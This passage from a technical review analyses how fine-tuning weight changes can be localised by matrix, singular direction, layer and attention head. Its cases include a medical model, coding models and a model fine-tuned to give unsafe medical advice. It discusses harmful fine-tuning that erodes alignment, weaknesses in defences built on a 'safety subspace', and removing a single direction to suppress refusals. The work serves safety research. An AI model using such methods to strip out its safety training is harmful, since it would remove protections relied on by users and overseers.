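The researchers also added the whole decoder change at reduced strength, as W₀ + tΔW. In the Gemma pair, retention was 0.255 at t = 0.1, 0.458 at 0.25, 0.863 at 0.5 and 0.974 at 1. Halving every matrix's change preserved 86 per cent of the gain, whereas adding the full change in a random 44 per cent of the parameters preserved 42 per cent.

This suggests that the changes in different matrices reinforce each other. The MLP change alone does as well as the whole change scaled to a strength of about 0.37, and the attention change alone does as well as the whole change scaled to about 0.19. If their effects added up on a single underlying scale, these two strengths would sum to 1, but they sum to 0.56. Accuracy levels off as the strength increases, so the gap from the section on whether effects add up does not show this reinforcement. That gap is 0.974 − 0.699 − 0.359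 = −0.084, which would suggest a slight overlap.

The Qwen pair shows overlap more clearly. The MLP matrices that write to the residual stream retained 0.512 on their own, but leaving them out lowered retention only from 1.183 to 1.159. Leaving out any one of the seven types of matrix still gave retention of at least 1.085. The MLP writing matrices would therefore seem to carry half the skill if a researcher only added parts, but would seem hardly to matter if the researcher only rolled parts back.

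Rolling back part of the weight change might also repair side effects, if that part caused them but contributed little to the medical gain. The researchers tested this on general benchmarks where MedGemma scored lower than Gemma. Rolling back the MLP change recovered 59 per cent of those losses but kept only 36 per cent of the medical gain, while rolling back the attention change recovered 28 per cent and kept 70 per cent. Halving the whole change did better on both counts, recovering 74 per cent of the losses and keeping 86 per cent of the gain. The recovery figures are uncertain because the researchers chose these benchmarks for their lower scores, and some of the drops were probably due to chance.

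The audit compared broad types of matrix, and its results support a distributed account at that level. The researchers did not split either medical update by layer or by singular direction. They found that the 32 largest singular directions of a typical MLP matrix's change in MedGemma held only 3 to 4 per cent of the change's energy, but, as the earlier sections showed, energy measures the size of a change, not its effect on behaviour.

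### Projecting a weight change onto a safety subspace

Splitting by matrix type cannot reveal a small subspace that runs through many matrices. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace for safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning depend on such a subspace existing, and protect it by restricting how later training can change the weights.

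The researchers first subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which its developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each matrix, they took the top k left singular vectors of this difference as the candidate safety subspace, with projector P. They then fine-tuned the aligned model and split the resulting weight change ΔW into PΔW, the part inside the subspace, and (I − P)ΔW, the part outside it. They repeated the tests with subspaces from models they had trained only on safe responses.

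In their first experiment, they fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers, then added PΔW to the aligned model. They measured maths accuracy in the first case and harmfulness, which a language model rated from 1 to 5, in the second. The controls used random singular vectors of the same difference, or the singular vectors of a random matrix. All three kinds of subspace had the same rank and kept the same share of the update's energy. The table applies the retention formula to their scores, with k at a quarter of the full rank and the two controls averaged.

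| Model | Maths gain, top directions | Maths gain, random | Harmfulness gain, top directions | Harmfulness gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful training equally, so they matter for learning in general and not for safety in particular. That fits the two smallest models well. In the other three, the top directions had a larger advantage over random ones for harmfulness than for maths, so they may be somewhat specific to safety. But the maths scores are rounded to one percentage point, which is 0.14 of the whole gain in Qwen2.5 7B, so the difference may be partly due to rounding.

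In the second experiment, they fine-tuned on a mixture of 80 per cent maths and 20 per cent harmful examples and kept only (I − P)ΔW. Maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together as k increased. If the subspace were specific to safety, the projection would have removed the harmful part of the training and left the maths. Removing the top directions reduced maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, but harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases.

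The third experiment compared the main subspaces of different weight changes, using the overlap measure from the section on choosing a subspace. If safety had its own subspace, the change from harmful fine-tuning should overlap most with the change from alignment, since harmful fine-tuning undoes alignment. In the aligned models, the harmful change instead overlapped most with the change from maths training. This is evidence against a dedicated safety subspace, but the harmful and maths changes shared a starting model and a training recipe, which could have raised their overlap.

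Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on maths prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those on the maths prompts. This is the weakest of the four tests, because it compares the directions along which activations vary most, and they may vary little along a direction that controls refusal.

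The results held for projections of one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 1.5B and for a different method of safety training. General knowledge scores stayed stable in the two models checked, so the projections had not simply damaged the models.

These experiments do not fully support the conclusion that safety "is not linearly separable". They tested subspaces made of the top singular directions of an alignment or safety update, and the smallest contained 1 per cent of each matrix's directions, or about 15 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. A single direction elsewhere could still control a safety behaviour. Glass and colleagues, for example, suppressed most refusals by removing one direction from the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a given model, but dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety. Their evidence gives good reason to doubt defences that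 rely on the top directions of the alignment update.

### Singular directions that help or harm

A weight change can also contain parts that push a behaviour in opposite directions. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, deliberately created such a case. They trained rank-16 LoRA updates on maths problems, pairing each question with the worked solution to a different question but keeping the correct final answer. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school maths problems from 77.6 to about 24 per cent.

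They then took each range of consecutive singular directions in turn, such as the 1st to 3rd or the 5th to 12th, and added only those directions to the starting model. In the Qwen models, ranges that contained the leading directions did serious damage, those in the middle helped, and the last few directions made little difference. The boundaries between these groups varied from model to model. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs.

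| Part of the update added to the starting model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.6% |
| All 16 directions | 23.8% |
| Leading direction only | 42.8% |
| The other 15 directions | 30.9% |
| All 16, scaled down to the length of the leading direction | 23.9% |
| A random rank-1 projection of the update | 80.1% |
| Leading direction, with each number stored in one bit | 83.2% |

The leading direction alone does a lot of damage, but removing it recovers only 7 points because the other 15 directions do even more damage by themselves. A researcher who saw only the keep-only result would wrongly expect removing the leading direction to repair the model.

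The last row shows that the same direction can harm at one strength and help at another. Storing each number in a single bit distorts the update and also shrinks it. David and colleagues found that simply scaling down the full-precision leading direction recovered most of the same accuracy. They explain this with a second-order approximation of a score U when the update A has strength α:

U(α) ≈ U(0) + α g·A − ½α² AᵀHA,

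where g is the gradient of the score at the starting model and H measures how quickly the benefit falls away. Suppose g·A = 4 and AᵀHA = 10. At full strength the score changes by 4 − 5 = −1, but at α = 0.4 it changes by 1.6 − 0.8 = +0.8. A singular direction that harms the model at full strength may therefore be useful but too large, and a researcher should test several strengths before calling it the source of the harm.

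The pattern was similar but weaker in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The starting model scored 25.0 per cent on 128 held-out questions. Runs of directions that included the leading one averaged 24.0 per cent, and those that started between the second and ninth directions averaged 28.7 to 31.8 per cent. These averages all come from the same 128 questions, and each question is worth 0.8 points, so they are weak evidence that the leading direction harms performance in this model.

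*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) reports another case in which a few directions carry an unwanted effect. The paper decomposes the fine-tuned matrix W, rather than ΔW, and compares its singular vectors with those of W₀. It calls a singular vector of W an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of W₀ is below a threshold. Such vectors can exist even when the singular vectors of W₀ span the whole space, because a vector spread evenly over 4,096 orthogonal directions has a cosine of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

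LoRA models had intruder dimensions among their ten largest singular directions, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did. In LLaMA2-7B, these dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256 but were absent at rank 2,048 in the model fine-tuned on maths. They are therefore better evidence about LoRA than about the task. Their singular values also rose during training.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then reduced the singular values of the intruder dimensions after training. The models became much better at predicting the kind of text they had seen before fine-tuning, and lost very little of the new skill. Much of the forgetting is therefore localised in these directions, but most of the skill is not. Scaling down other singular vectors did not have this effect, so general shrinkage is an unlikely explanation. The edit does not exactly undo part of ΔW, though, because a singular direction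 of W can also contain a little of W₀.

### Splitting by layer

Splitting the weight change gave a much clearer result for the two coding models in *Correctness vs Efficiency* than for the medical models. The coding models came from the same starting point and differed in how strictly training penalised slow programs. The difference between their weights was almost uniform across layers, but the middle layers produced the whole shift in behaviour, as described in the section on choosing a subspace.

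The researchers built hybrids by taking the first k of the 64 layers from one model and the rest from the other, with k at 16, 24, 32 and 48. On the hard problems, replacing only the first or the last 16 layers changed the number of programs that timed out by fewer than 6. They also swapped the middle block, layers 16 to 47, in both directions.

Layers 16 to 47 are half of the network, and the other half received about the same amount of weight change, so it serves as a matched control. Putting the strict model's middle layers into the lenient model gives the same weights as putting the lenient model's outer layers into the strict one, so each hybrid tests both halves. The middle half was sufficient and the outer half was not. In the medical audit, by contrast, random sets of equal size did about as well as the named part. All the hybrids solved about as many problems as the original models,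 with success rates of 32.8 to 37.4 per cent, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

The behaviour is still not localised in a small part of the network, since half the layers carry it. The update was high-rank within each layer, and the researchers did not test whether a few directions in the middle layers would be enough to produce the behaviour.

### Seventeen heads against one direction

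Attention heads are a finer unit than layers. An exploratory 2026 experiment compared a set of heads with a single direction in a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The researcher ran the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the output of selected units from the starting model into the fine-tuned one, rather than splitting weights.

The 1,008 candidate units were 784 attention heads and 224 groups of MLP neurons. The researcher took the 200 that fine-tuning had changed most and tested each alone on multiple-choice medical questions. The researcher then built up a set one unit at a time, keeping a unit if it made the safe answers more likely without lowering a science score too far. The search ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model then judged the replies to 36 new medical questions without knowing which method had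 produced each one.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned model with 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned model with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The gap between 27 and 10 safe answers is too large to be chance, but the comparison favours the heads. The search chose them for their effect on the same kind of question, while the direction was just a difference of means. Each head in this model outputs 128 numbers, so copying 17 heads replaces 2,176 numbers per token with healthy values, whereas removing a direction deletes one number without replacing it. A fairer comparison would replace the values in a subspace of similar rank with the starting model's values.

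The experiment controlled for the number of units only on multiple-choice scores, where the chosen heads raised the safe answer's lead by 8.0 and 17 random units raised it by 1.5. The chosen heads also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of their effect was not specific to medicine. The experiment used one training run per model. In a repeat on Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the starting model, but only after the researcher loosened the limit on the science score for that model.

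The result also doesn't show that fine-tuning changed those heads. According to the researcher, the training altered only an MLP matrix that writes to the residual stream. If so, the 17 heads had the same weights in both models and only passed on a signal from the altered matrix, so rolling back their weights would have done nothing. But then the first filter, which kept the most-changed units, should have selected only MLP groups, so the description of the training or of the filter must be incomplete. Copying activations can show which heads the behaviour passes through, but testing whether the changes that cause it are in those heads requires rolling back their weights.
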